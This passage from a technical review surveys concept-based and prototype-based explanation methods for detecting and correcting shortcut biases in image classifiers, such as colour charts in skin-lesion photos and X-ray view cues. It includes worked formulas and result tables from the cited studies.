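
where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if biased and clean networks produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The classifiers in the experiments were not good enough for this formula to hold, which is why the team reports accuracy instead.

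The experiments used two collections of computer-generated shapes and three artefacts: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The concept method was CME rather than TCAV. CME predicts which concepts an image contains from a network's activations.

| Shapes | Artefact | Saliency maps | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
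| Flat | Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D | Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D | Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5, and concepts usually did worst. Most surprisingly, for 3D shapes, the classifier could recognise a biased network at least 98% of the time from the saliency map of an image that did not contain the artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues write that a person would see no obvious sign of a bias in these maps.

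The two studies are compatible because Cardozo and colleagues measured whether an explanation contains any trace of the bias, while Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a user would notice it. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from 140 labelled networks, and all the biased ones relied on the same artefact as the networks in the test. The engineer has no such collection, and to create one she would have to decide which artefact to plant.

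A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on networks biased by squares and stripes, then check whether it recognises a bias towards noise. If that worked on realistic images, developers could use such a classifier to screen finished networks for unknown shortcuts.

### Measuring and correcting a suspected bias

A user who suspects a bias also needs to know how serious it is. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, tested whether TCAV can help with this. They trained five networks to distinguish doctors from nurses and varied the share of men among the doctors, with the same share of women among the nurses. They then compared two numbers for each network. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation. The TCAV gap is the difference between the scores for the concepts "man" and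 "woman". Both are averages over the two occupations, in percentage points:

| Men among the training doctors | Accuracy gap | TCAV gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 34.5 |

TCAV clearly distinguished the balanced network from the other four, so it could confirm a suspicion about gender. But it was a poor measure of how much the bias affected accuracy. The network with 75% male doctors had a larger TCAV gap than the network with no male doctors, although its accuracy gap was one-seventh as large.

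Some of the individual scores are also hard to explain. Tong and Kagal used pictures of women as the negative examples for "man" and pictures of men as the negative examples for "woman". This makes the CAVs relative, so the two scores should add up to about 100%, but for the doctor class in the balanced network they were 89% and 82%. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than any single score.

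Tong and Kagal also warn that some biases, such as those in image quality, lighting or rotation, affect the whole image and are difficult to represent with example pictures. The blur that TCAV struggled to detect is a similar bias. Concept pictures can also introduce their own biases. Most of the people in the gender pictures were white, so the "gender" direction partly measured race, which raised the scores for volleyball players.

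Many methods for correcting a bias also require someone to identify it first. Delzer and Bender did not repeat the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. Their 2026 study compares five ways to correct a network that relies on a shortcut. One of them, P-ClArC, uses a CAV. The developer labels images with and without the artefact, fits a CAV $v$ of length 1, and replaces the activations $a$ of every image with

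$$a' = a - v\,\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the artefact. Suppose that $v \cdot a$ is 5 for an X-ray with a tag and $v \cdot z$ is 1. The formula subtracts 4 along the CAV, so the tagged X-ray ends up with the same value as an average untagged one. Later layers can then no longer use that direction to tell them apart. If the CAV also captures something useful, such as a sign of disease, the correction removes part of that too.

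This method and three of the others need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels automatically with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups similar saliency maps so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with datasets in which very few images broke the spurious pattern, which are the datasets where a network is most likely to learn the shortcut.

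The most consistently effective method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no such labels. It alters an image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the altered image really belongs to the new class. If the method makes a watermark bolder and the prediction changes from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher can see that the face has not changed. The teacher can be a human expert, who need not have thought of watermarks beforehand.

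### Colour charts and emergency-room X-rays

Prototype networks do not need a predefined list of concepts, so their prototypes can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. *XAI for Skin Cancer Detection with Prototypes and Non-Expert Supervision* (2024) lists hair, rulers, air bubbles and black edges as artefacts that prototypes for skin lesions can represent.

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, examined a well-known shortcut of this kind. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, half of the images of benign lesions contain oval colour patches used for calibration, while none of the images of malignant lesions do. PIP-Net reached 94.1% accuracy on the test images and correctly classified every benign lesion with colour patches, so ordinary testing gave no sign of a problem.

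The team found that 43 of PIP-Net's prototypes matched colour charts. To check whether these prototypes affected its classifications, they pasted charts into photographs of malignant lesions. The share that PIP-Net correctly classified as malignant fell from 67.0% to 9.1%. In a hospital, such a network could miss a patient's cancer because of a chart in the photograph.

They then set the weights of the chart prototypes to zero, without retraining the network. Its accuracy on malignant lesions with pasted charts rose to 65.7%, close to the 69.3% it now reached on those without charts. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 0.6 points. This is strong evidence that the shortcut worked almost entirely through these prototypes, and that a user can remove it by switching them off.

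The researchers already knew about the charts and used existing outlines of them to find the relevant prototypes, so the test does not show that a user would have discovered the charts. They point out that a person could have found these prototypes by hand, since the network used only 119. That seems plausible for brightly coloured objects that fill a patch.

In a second example, Nauta and colleagues came closer to discovering an unsuspected bias. They trained PIP-Net to detect hip fractures in X-rays from a Dutch hospital, and it reached 94.0% accuracy. When they looked through the prototypes, they noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards a fracture responded only to one view of the hip. The hospital takes this view only in the emergency room, for patients who cannot move, and people with a broken hip often can't. The network could therefore predict a fracture partly from the way the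 X-ray was taken.

The team switched off these prototypes too. For about half of the images with that view, both class scores then dropped to zero and the network abstained, apparently because it had found no other evidence in those X-rays. Abstaining is safer than guessing confidently from the view, but the corrected network doesn't help with many of the patients most likely to have a fracture.

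The view is a property of the whole X-ray, so a single small patch could hardly have revealed it. A person can notice it by comparing the images that match a prototype and seeing that they all show the hip from the same angle. The person also needs to know when the hospital takes that view.

Inspecting prototypes revealed other problems in the data. One prototype for ankle fractures matched casts and splints, which appear in follow-up X-rays that the hospital had meant to exclude. Another prototype, for metal implants, matched a hand X-ray that someone had mislabelled as normal.

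### Making a network forget a prototype

Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) argue in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* that switching off a prototype is riskier in a ProtoPNet. If a developer deletes a prototype and retrains the network, another prototype can learn the same shortcut. The developer could instead retrain only the last layer, but a network that relied heavily on the shortcut may have learned few other useful prototypes.

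Their example is a network that learns from photographs in which every crested auklet, a small seabird, has a blue square next to it. The network comes to rely on the square and mistakes an albatross with a blue square for an auklet. Their tool, ProtoPDebug, shows the user the training images that best match each prototype. If the user marks a match as irrelevant, the program cuts out the highlighted region and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. It then retrains the network with an additional loss, which Bontempelli and colleagues write as

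$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p\,\in\,P_y,\ f\,\in\,F_y} \text{sim}(p,f)$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, and $F_y$ contains the patches that are forbidden for that class. For each class, the loss takes the highest similarity between any of its prototypes and any of its forbidden patches. Training lowers this similarity, which pushes the faulty prototype away from the blue square and stops another prototype from taking its place. A second loss protects prototypes that the user wants to keep. After training, the user inspects the new prototypes and repeats the process until no irrelevant ones are left.

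The earlier IAIA-BL approach requires people to mark irrelevant pixels image by image. With ProtoPDebug, one mark on a blue square applies to every image that contains a similar square. The user can also forbid a feature for some classes only. For example, snow may help recognise winter scenes but not distinguish dogs from wolves. Bontempelli and colleagues report better results than earlier debugging methods with much less work for the user, and an online experiment with laypeople confirmed that the task was simple.

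Debugging a ProtoPNet can still take a long time. A network for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes, so a user who looks at five images for each must inspect 10,000 images in every round. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* addresses the delay caused by retraining with a method that finds many equally good ProtoPNets at once, so a user who rejects a prototype can switch straight to a network without it. Donnelly and colleagues used the method to remove a planted bias from a bird classifier and to debug a skin-cancer classifier. Neither tool helps until the user has recognised a prototype as a problem.

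### How a shortcut can stay hidden among the prototypes

Bontempelli and colleagues base their method on the observation that a shortcut can affect a ProtoPNet's output only if a prototype responds to it. This is true by design, but a prototype can respond to a shortcut without showing it in a form a person would notice.

A shortcut is easiest to notice if it fits into a patch. Of the three artefacts that Adebayo and colleagues planted, the hospital tag fits best, because a patch could show most of it. A patch could contain only a short piece of the stripes, but straight lines across a hand would still look out of place. A user who saw a patch of blurred background might blame the scenery behind the dog rather than the blur. Adebayo and colleagues tested only post hoc methods, so their results don't show how often users of a prototype network would make this mistake.

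The display must also put the patch in the right place. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's usual rectangle is an imprecise guide to the pixels that mattered. A user could miss a tag because the rectangle lies beside it, or blame a leaf when the network matched the bird. ProtoPDebug cuts its forbidden patches from the highlighted region, so a misplaced highlight could also teach the network to ignore a useful feature and keep the shortcut.

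Even a correctly placed patch may not reveal what the network used. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, a ProtoPNet relied on traces of JPEG compression, but its explanations showed ordinary parts of birds, so a user of ProtoPDebug would have had no reason to forbid any of them. Elhadri and colleagues point out that when a prototype represents several things at once, a person cannot easily decide whether to remove it. For example, forbidding a prototype that responds to both a bird's head and the compression traces would discard the head too.

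Recognising a shortcut can also take expert knowledge, and experts may disagree or be unsure. One of PIP-Net's two most important prototypes for hip fractures matched the joint where the thigh bone meets the pelvis, although the fracture is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the network may have detected signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age and make fractures more likely. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the hospital wants the network to do. These signs are a reasonable clue to a patient's risk, but a doctor checking for a broken bone may not want the network to use them. Some of the ankle prototypes matched soft tissue at the top of the foot, where the team saw no medical reason to look, and seeing the matched patches did not tell them what the network had found there.

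## Can concepts be discovered from the model instead of chosen in advance?

When Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, TCAV did not reveal this unless somebody had already thought to test for tags. Since 2019, researchers have tried to avoid this problem by extracting concepts from a network's activations. A person still has to look at the results, but doesn't have to guess the concepts beforehand.

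### ACE: grouping pieces of photographs

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which takes a trained classifier and about 50 images of one class, such as police vans. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments (connected areas of similar colour), because large segments can capture whole objects and small ones can capture textures. Fifty images yield 7,250 segments.

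ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, ignoring its proportions, and runs it through the network. It then uses k-means to group segments with similar activations. K-means assigns each segment to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its segments. After removing segments far from their cluster's centre, ACE treats each cluster as a concept and calculates its TCAV score for the class.

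Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The team then looked at 50 training images and found jerseys in 48 of them. The researchers did not start with a suspicion about jerseys, whereas the surprising results in the original TCAV experiments did begin with a suspicion.

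The team also tested whether the concepts were enough to produce the prediction by pasting examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. For example, jerseys were enough for it to predict "basketball", even without a game around them.

Thirty people picked the odd one out from sets of image segments 99% of the time for discovered concepts, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less about what the discovered concepts were. When they described each one in a single word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

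ACE's segments are a weak point because ACE draws their borders without using the network. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) argue in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* that ACE therefore explains image regions rather than concepts inside the network, and that the enlarged segments are probably unlike anything the network saw in training. Fel and colleagues point out that ACE fills the space around a segment with a uniform value, which can bias the result, and that each segment can belong to only one cluster.

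Removing the outliers could also remove a shortcut. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, grass appears in only one photograph of a police van, and ACE should discard the grass as unrelated to the class. But if two of 50 X-rays contained a hospital tag, ACE might discard the tag for the same reason.

### Splitting activations into parts

A patch can show a saw blade and a tree trunk at the same time. Clustering has to put it in one group, while non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) can give it an amount of each. The method starts with a table $A$ that has one row of activations per patch, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

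$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is the direction of one concept in the activation space, like a CAV, and each row of $U$ contains the amounts of the concepts in one patch. None of the numbers may be negative. With three patches, three activations and two concepts, the result might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 6 \\ 4 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

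If the two directions stand for "blade" and "trunk", the first patch contains one unit of blade and the second contains two units of trunk. The third contains both, since 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). The algorithm receives only $A$ and the number of concepts. It alternates between adjusting $U$ and $W$ to reduce the squared error, which rarely reaches zero with real activations.

The concepts NMF finds depend on which patches are available. Without the first patch, the directions (4, 3, 3) and (0, 1, 3) would reproduce the other two patches just as well, and "blade with trunk" would be a single concept. NMF may therefore fail to separate a shortcut from the real object if the two always appear in the same patch.

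Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, apply NMF to every position of a network's last feature map, using images from one class. An advantage of their method, ICE, is that it keeps track of what the concepts leave out. In a network that averages the last grid and takes a weighted sum, such as ResNet-50, the class score is exactly

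$$S_c = \bar{u}\,W w_c + \bar{r}\,w_c + b$$

where $\bar{u}$ contains the average amount of each concept, $\bar{r}$ is the average of the remainder $A - UW$, $w_c$ contains the class's weights, and $b$ is a constant. If the weights in the example were (1, 1, 0), each unit of blade would add 3 to the score and each unit of trunk would add 1. The third patch would get 6 from the blade and 1 from the trunk.

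As with IBD, a large remainder warns the user that the concepts don't account for the whole prediction.

Zhang and colleagues tested 5 to 50 concepts per class on two ResNet-50 networks, one for ImageNet and one for birds. Using more concepts reproduced the networks' predictions more closely. With at least 30 per class, replacing the original activations with $UW$ lowered accuracy by 2% to 5%. Clustering performed worst because it records only which group each position belongs to. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts, reproduced the predictions somewhat better than NMF, but people found the NMF concepts easier to interpret.

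### How CRAFT chooses its crops

Fel and colleagues used CRAFT to explain why a network classified an astronaut as a shovel. To explain "shovel", CRAFT uses the images that the network classifies as shovels, whatever their labels. ACE instead starts from images that really belong to the class, so it would never include the astronaut.

CRAFT takes what the paper describes as random crops from these images, enlarges them to full size, averages each crop's activations over the grid and applies NMF. Many networks train on cropped photographs, so these crops should resemble their training data more than ACE's padded segments do. This might not be true for a network trained only on whole X-rays.

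This step again uses fixed patches. Fel and colleagues' published software requires the user to set a patch size and the number of concepts, and they recommend at least 500 images per class. In another implementation, they set the defaults to 64 pixels and 20 concepts. A 64-pixel square covers about 8% of a 224-pixel image, which is large enough to show the engine of a chainsaw but too small to show an enlarged heart.

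If a concept seems to combine several others, CRAFT can split it into narrower ones by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. When 73 volunteers judged whether a crop fitted better with the original group of crops or a narrower one, they chose the narrower group about 75% of the time.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the rest of the network to get a score $Y$. The importance of concept $i$, called its total Sobol index, is

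$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid \text{all } M \text{ except } M_i)\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every concept except $i$ stays fixed. For the third patch in the example, the score is $6M_1 + M_2$, and the two terms have variances in the ratio 36 to 1. The blade therefore gets an importance of 97% and the trunk 3%, while TCAV would give both a 1 because both raise the score. However, the Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score, so a blade that lowered it by 6 would also get 97%.

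Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the activations of 100,000 ImageNet images in order of importance. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking, so the Sobol ranking better identified the concepts the network used.

They also tested whether the concepts help people work out an unknown rule. Participants saw a few images with a classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images without any explanation. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves and had a known bias. The others identified leaves and told red foxes from kit foxes. Averaged over three sessions, participants predicted this share of the answers correctly:

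| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM (a saliency map) | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky and wolf result is good evidence that people can find a bias from discovered concepts, because participants had to infer the rule themselves. However, the case was favourable, with only two classes and one strong bias. For the foxes, people did worse with concepts than with no explanation, so a plausible set of crops can also mislead people.

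### Dictionaries with thousands of entries

ICE and CRAFT describe each class with a few dozen concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one dictionary for all classes, usually with many more entries than the layer has activations. The idea is that a network may represent more features than it has activations, by giving each feature a direction of its own. For the activations $x$ at one grid position, an SAE calculates

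$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, gives the amount of every dictionary entry in $z$. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) The second step, the decoder, adds up the entries' directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to rebuild the activations. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

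The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises large amounts. Suppose that $x$ is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The SAE can rebuild $x$ exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, with a penalty of $7\lambda$, or from 5 units of the third, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Using the single entry gives a lower loss, which is why only a few entries are active at once.

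The loss doesn't require an entry to mean something to a person. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether entries do in a ConvNeXt-Tiny network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The sparse autoencoder had 8,192 entries for the 768 activations at each position of the 7 × 7 grid, and it reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations.

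Sharma inspected the patches that most strongly activated the 100 strongest entries and selected eight entries that seemed interpretable. Most had a main theme, such as the struts between a biplane's wings, but none was limited to a single theme. One entry responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and its 50 strongest patches all came from Boeing 737s. Calling it "landing gear" would therefore leave out part of what it represents.

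For each of the eight entries, Sharma took these 50 patches and measured what happened when the region or the entry itself was missing:

| Change | Average fall in the score of the true class | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur 3 × 3 grid positions around the patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the entry to zero at all positions | 0.10 | 0% |
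| Set a random entry to zero at all positions | 0.00 | 0% |

The entries identified regions that mattered to the network, but removing any single entry had little effect. Blurring removes everything in up to nine of the 49 grid positions, including evidence that other entries represent. Sharma suggests that the network spreads its evidence over several entries and positions. If so, removing related entries together could have a much larger effect, but the study removed them only one at a time.

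### Searching ImageNet for biases

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses an SAE to look for biases in a collection of labelled images. It takes the activations from CLIP, a large model that matches images with texts, instead of from the classifier being checked. It trains the SAE on ImageNet images without using their labels. GPT-4o, a language model that also processes images, then writes a short description of each entry from the images that activate it most.

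To sort the concepts for a class, ConceptScope masks parts of the class's images and measures how well the result still matches the class name. Let $P(x)$ be CLIP's similarity between image $x$ and the name, and let $m$ be a mask that keeps only the region of a concept. The alignment score is the average of two ratios:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{avg}\,\frac{P(x)}{P(x \text{ without } m)} + \text{avg}\,\frac{P(x \text{ within } m)}{P(x)}\right)$$

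The first ratio is high when the class is hard to recognise without the concept, and the second is high when the concept alone is enough. Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle has a similarity of 0.30 to its class name. If the similarity is 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell, the score for "shell" is (1.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.2. If the similarity is 0.29 without the beach and 0.15 with only the beach, the score for "beach" is about 0.77.

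Concepts that score far enough above the class's average are target concepts, which belong to the object itself. All others are context concepts. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class's images is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the context concepts. In ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle class, the shell would be a target concept. The beach would be a bias, because about 75% of the images show the turtle on a beach and only 15% show it underwater.

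This threshold is loose. Choi and Lim define a bias as a concept that occurs disproportionately often with a class, but their formula compares the concept only with other concepts in the same class. A concept that is common in all photographs, such as people, could therefore count as a bias for many classes. ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 biases per class.

Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on collections with known biases, such as Waterbirds, in which the background is linked to the kind of bird. For each suspected bias, they retrieved the ten test images that activated the concept most and counted how many really contained the spurious attribute:

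| Collection | DOMINO | FACTS | ViG-Bias | ConceptScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | 87.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NICO++ (75) | 24.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| NICO++ (90) | 24.0% | 60.8% | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| NICO++ (95) | 24.0% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 74.0% |

The number after NICO++ is the strength of the spurious correlation in the training images. The first two collections are too easy to separate the best methods, but ConceptScope has a clear lead on NICO++. ConceptScope examines the training images directly, while the three other methods train a classifier and analyse its failures, so they can miss a bias if the test images contain no exceptions to it.

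It also found biases that nobody had annotated. In ImageNet, photographs of necklaces often include mannequins, and the class "bridegroom" is linked to East Asian settings. In the scene dataset SUN397, ice rinks are linked to New York City. The concept names are interpretations, so an entry called "New York City" might respond to any skyscrapers around a rink.

ConceptScope can find only what CLIP represents. If a classifier relied on JPEG traces that CLIP ignores, no SAE entry would represent them. In a test of six kinds of concept, ConceptScope achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.83 for objects but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions. Its average of 0.72 was still higher than the best caption-based method's 0.58. Choi and Lim recommend training the SAE on medical images, perhaps with a different underlying model, before using ConceptScope in medicine.

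CLIP's own associations can also affect the sorting. If CLIP strongly associated beaches with turtles, covering the beach would lower the similarity, and ConceptScope might classify "beach" as a target, which would hide the bias. The masks also have only 16 × 16 positions, so a mask for a small necklace may include part of the mannequin.

### Blurred tissue on pathology slides

Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, built a classifier directly on SAE entries to detect cancer in microscope scans of tissue. The scans are so large that the team cut them into patches of 256 × 256 pixels. The SAE had 2,048 entries and used activations from CONCH, an existing network for pathology images. Only 74 of these entries were active in any of the 7.7 million patches.

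With so few concepts, a pathologist could inspect the ten strongest patches for each one. Five concepts showed artefacts. The classifier multiplies the amount of each concept by a weight and adds up the results over the slide, counting patches it treats as relevant more heavily. The team could therefore calculate how much each concept contributed to a prediction. In the prostate cancer classifier, three of the ten largest contributors represented out-of-focus areas and tissue borders, which have no diagnostic meaning.

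Sun and colleagues set the unwanted concepts to zero and retrained the classifier. Accuracy for prostate cancer stayed at 91.6%, and accuracy for breast cancer that had spread rose from 90.7% to 92.6%. The AUC fell slightly in both cases, from 0.970 to 0.964 and from 0.918 to 0.913. The classifier evidently performed well without these concepts.

This is a useful discovery, because nobody had to list the artefacts beforehand and the contributions come from the classifier's own calculation. But the correction may be incomplete, because poor focus could also change the amounts of the remaining concepts. The team did not test whether blurring a slide still affected the prediction. The method also creates a new classifier, so a hospital could not use it to explain one it already has.

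### Typical combinations of concepts

A shortcut can be easier to notice in how a network combines concepts than in a long list of them. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, by Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, presents prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which summarise each class by its typical combinations of concepts. A PCX prototype describes a whole prediction, whereas a ProtoPNet prototype represents one patch.

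PCX treats each activation channel of a layer as a concept. For every training image, it divides the class score among the channels, working backwards through the network, and records the shares in a list $\nu$. It then fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the lists of one class:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

The centre $\mu_i$ of each distribution is a prototype, $\Sigma_i$ describes how the lists vary around it, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the class. One prototype for "flamingo" might describe birds standing in water and another close-ups. For a new image, the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. In one example, red accounted for 1.3% of the evidence instead of the usual 4.3%, and water for 4.3% instead of 2.3%. A very low $p(\nu)$ means the prediction as a whole is unusual.

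The prototypes exposed several shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers. The most characteristic concept for "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the entire image. Some unusual predictions for the same class came from photographs of cats in boxes, where the network used the cat as evidence for a carton. Dreyer and colleagues also found that a network associated blur with the class "Windsor tie", because many of the training images had low resolution.

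PCX can represent properties of the whole image, such as the watermark and the blur, because it sums a channel's contribution over all positions and does not require a patch size. A person still has to recognise blur as the common property of the example images. The user must also choose the number of prototypes, and the distributions become unreliable when a class has few images.

PCX uses the activations' contributions to the class score rather than the activations themselves. Dreyer and colleagues found that contributions were much better at separating similar classes and detecting outliers. With ResNet-18, for example, the outlier detection score was 78.8 for contributions and 60.8 for average activations. A strong activation can come from something in the image that has little effect on the class score.

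### In the data or used by the model

Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, but ACE found that it was unimportant to the network. Jerseys appear in almost every photograph of basketball, and the network did use them. A feature can therefore be common in a class without affecting the classifier. To find out whether it does, researchers can change the feature and measure how the classifier responds:

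| Study | What the researchers changed | Whose output they measured |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Segments in the image | The classifier they explained |
| ICE | Activations, rebuilt from the concepts | The classifier they explained |
| CRAFT | Amounts of concepts in the activations | The classifier they explained |
| Sharma | Image regions and single SAE entries | The classifier they explained |
| PCX | Channels, set to zero | The classifier they explained |
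| Sun and colleagues | SAE entries, set to zero before retraining | A new classifier |
| ConceptScope | Image regions | CLIP |

It matters whether the change is made to the pixels or to the activations. Covering part of a photograph can produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the network may respond to the cover itself. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) compared covering or blurring pixels with subtracting an SAE concept from the activations. On collages of four small pictures, subtraction left the activations closer to those of real images than covering or blurring did, in all six networks they tested. They studied similarity between images rather than classification, but the same subtraction can also be done in a classifier. It can still remove too much if the concept is a mixture,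 or have little effect if other dictionary entries contain the same evidence, as Sharma's results suggest.

Choi and Lim did examine classifiers, but without changing the images. They grouped ImageNet's test images by how strongly the target and bias concepts appeared, and compared the accuracy of 34 models across the groups. Accuracy tended to be highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak. This suggests that the models benefit from the bias concepts. But turtles away from the beach may also be smaller in the picture or partly under water, which would make them harder for any model to recognise.

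ConceptScope's finding about mannequins therefore describes ImageNet. To test whether a particular classifier uses mannequins as evidence for a necklace, a researcher could edit them out of photographs of necklaces, or subtract the mannequin concept from the classifier's activations, and measure the change in the "necklace" score.

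## Does a very large list of named concepts solve the problem?

The discovery methods find a concept first, and someone then has to name it. The opposite approach starts with so many names that the right one is probably among them. With TCAV, a user would need a set of example pictures for every name. Vision-language models such as CLIP remove this requirement by turning images and phrases into vectors that can be compared directly, so a program can score every image against every word in a dictionary.

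### Screening a dictionary

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to OpenFlamingo, a family of models that take images and text and produce text. A written prompt turns such a model into a classifier. For skin lesions, the class score $S$ is the log-probability that the model completes the prompt with "malignant", adjusted for the length of the word.

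Their method, visual concept ranking (VCR), begins with a collection of unlabelled images. An open version of CLIP calculates the cosine similarity between every image and every word. For word $k$, this gives a list $y_k$ with one number per image. VCR then records the activations of OpenFlamingo for the same images in a table $A$, with one row per image, and looks for weights that predict the similarities from the activations:

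$$w_k = \arg\min_{w}\ \lVert Aw - y_k\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, many different sets of weights would fit equally well, because there are thousands of activations but only hundreds of images. Scaled to length 1, the weights form a CAV, $v_k$. The importance of the word is the average sensitivity over the $N$ images:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k$$

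where $a_i$ contains the activations for image $i$. Unlike a TCAV score, this average keeps the size of each sensitivity.

Longer lists add little running time. With 328 images, a run took 60 to 90 seconds, and expanding the list from 500 words to 20,000 added only eight seconds.

To test VCR, Janizek and colleagues trained OpenFlamingo on simple drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. They varied how well each feature predicted the label, then measured how much the feature's presence changed the model's output. Across 800 comparisons, the correlation between VCR's scores and the measured effects was 0.53. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but VCR failed on the two position pairs (left or right, top or bottom).

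In two of the successful pairs, the words the team expected were not significant, so the team looked at the top results and used "loops" for empty shapes and "bars" for stripes instead. This makes the test easier than a real audit, in which nobody knows which feature the words should describe.

In a second, more convincing test, the team trained models on drawings in which one feature usually went with the negative label, then ran VCR on drawings in which it usually went with the positive one. VCR correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of 60 models. Correlating CLIP's labels with the model's output gave the correct direction in 18%, because the correlation reflected the pattern in the new drawings instead of what the model had learned.

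### Ink, scalps and wires

For skin lesions, the list contained the 20,000 most common English words and a set of dermatology terms. In one version of OpenFlamingo, the words that raised the "malignant" score included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that matched these concepts best showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Both terms helped the team find the surgical ink, although neither names it.

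At least one of the two terms was significant for darker skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but for lighter skin only without them. The team checked this by adding four purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin, and the dots raised the score in the same three settings. Researchers already knew that skin classifiers can rely on ink. The new finding is that this reliance depended on the prompt and the skin type.

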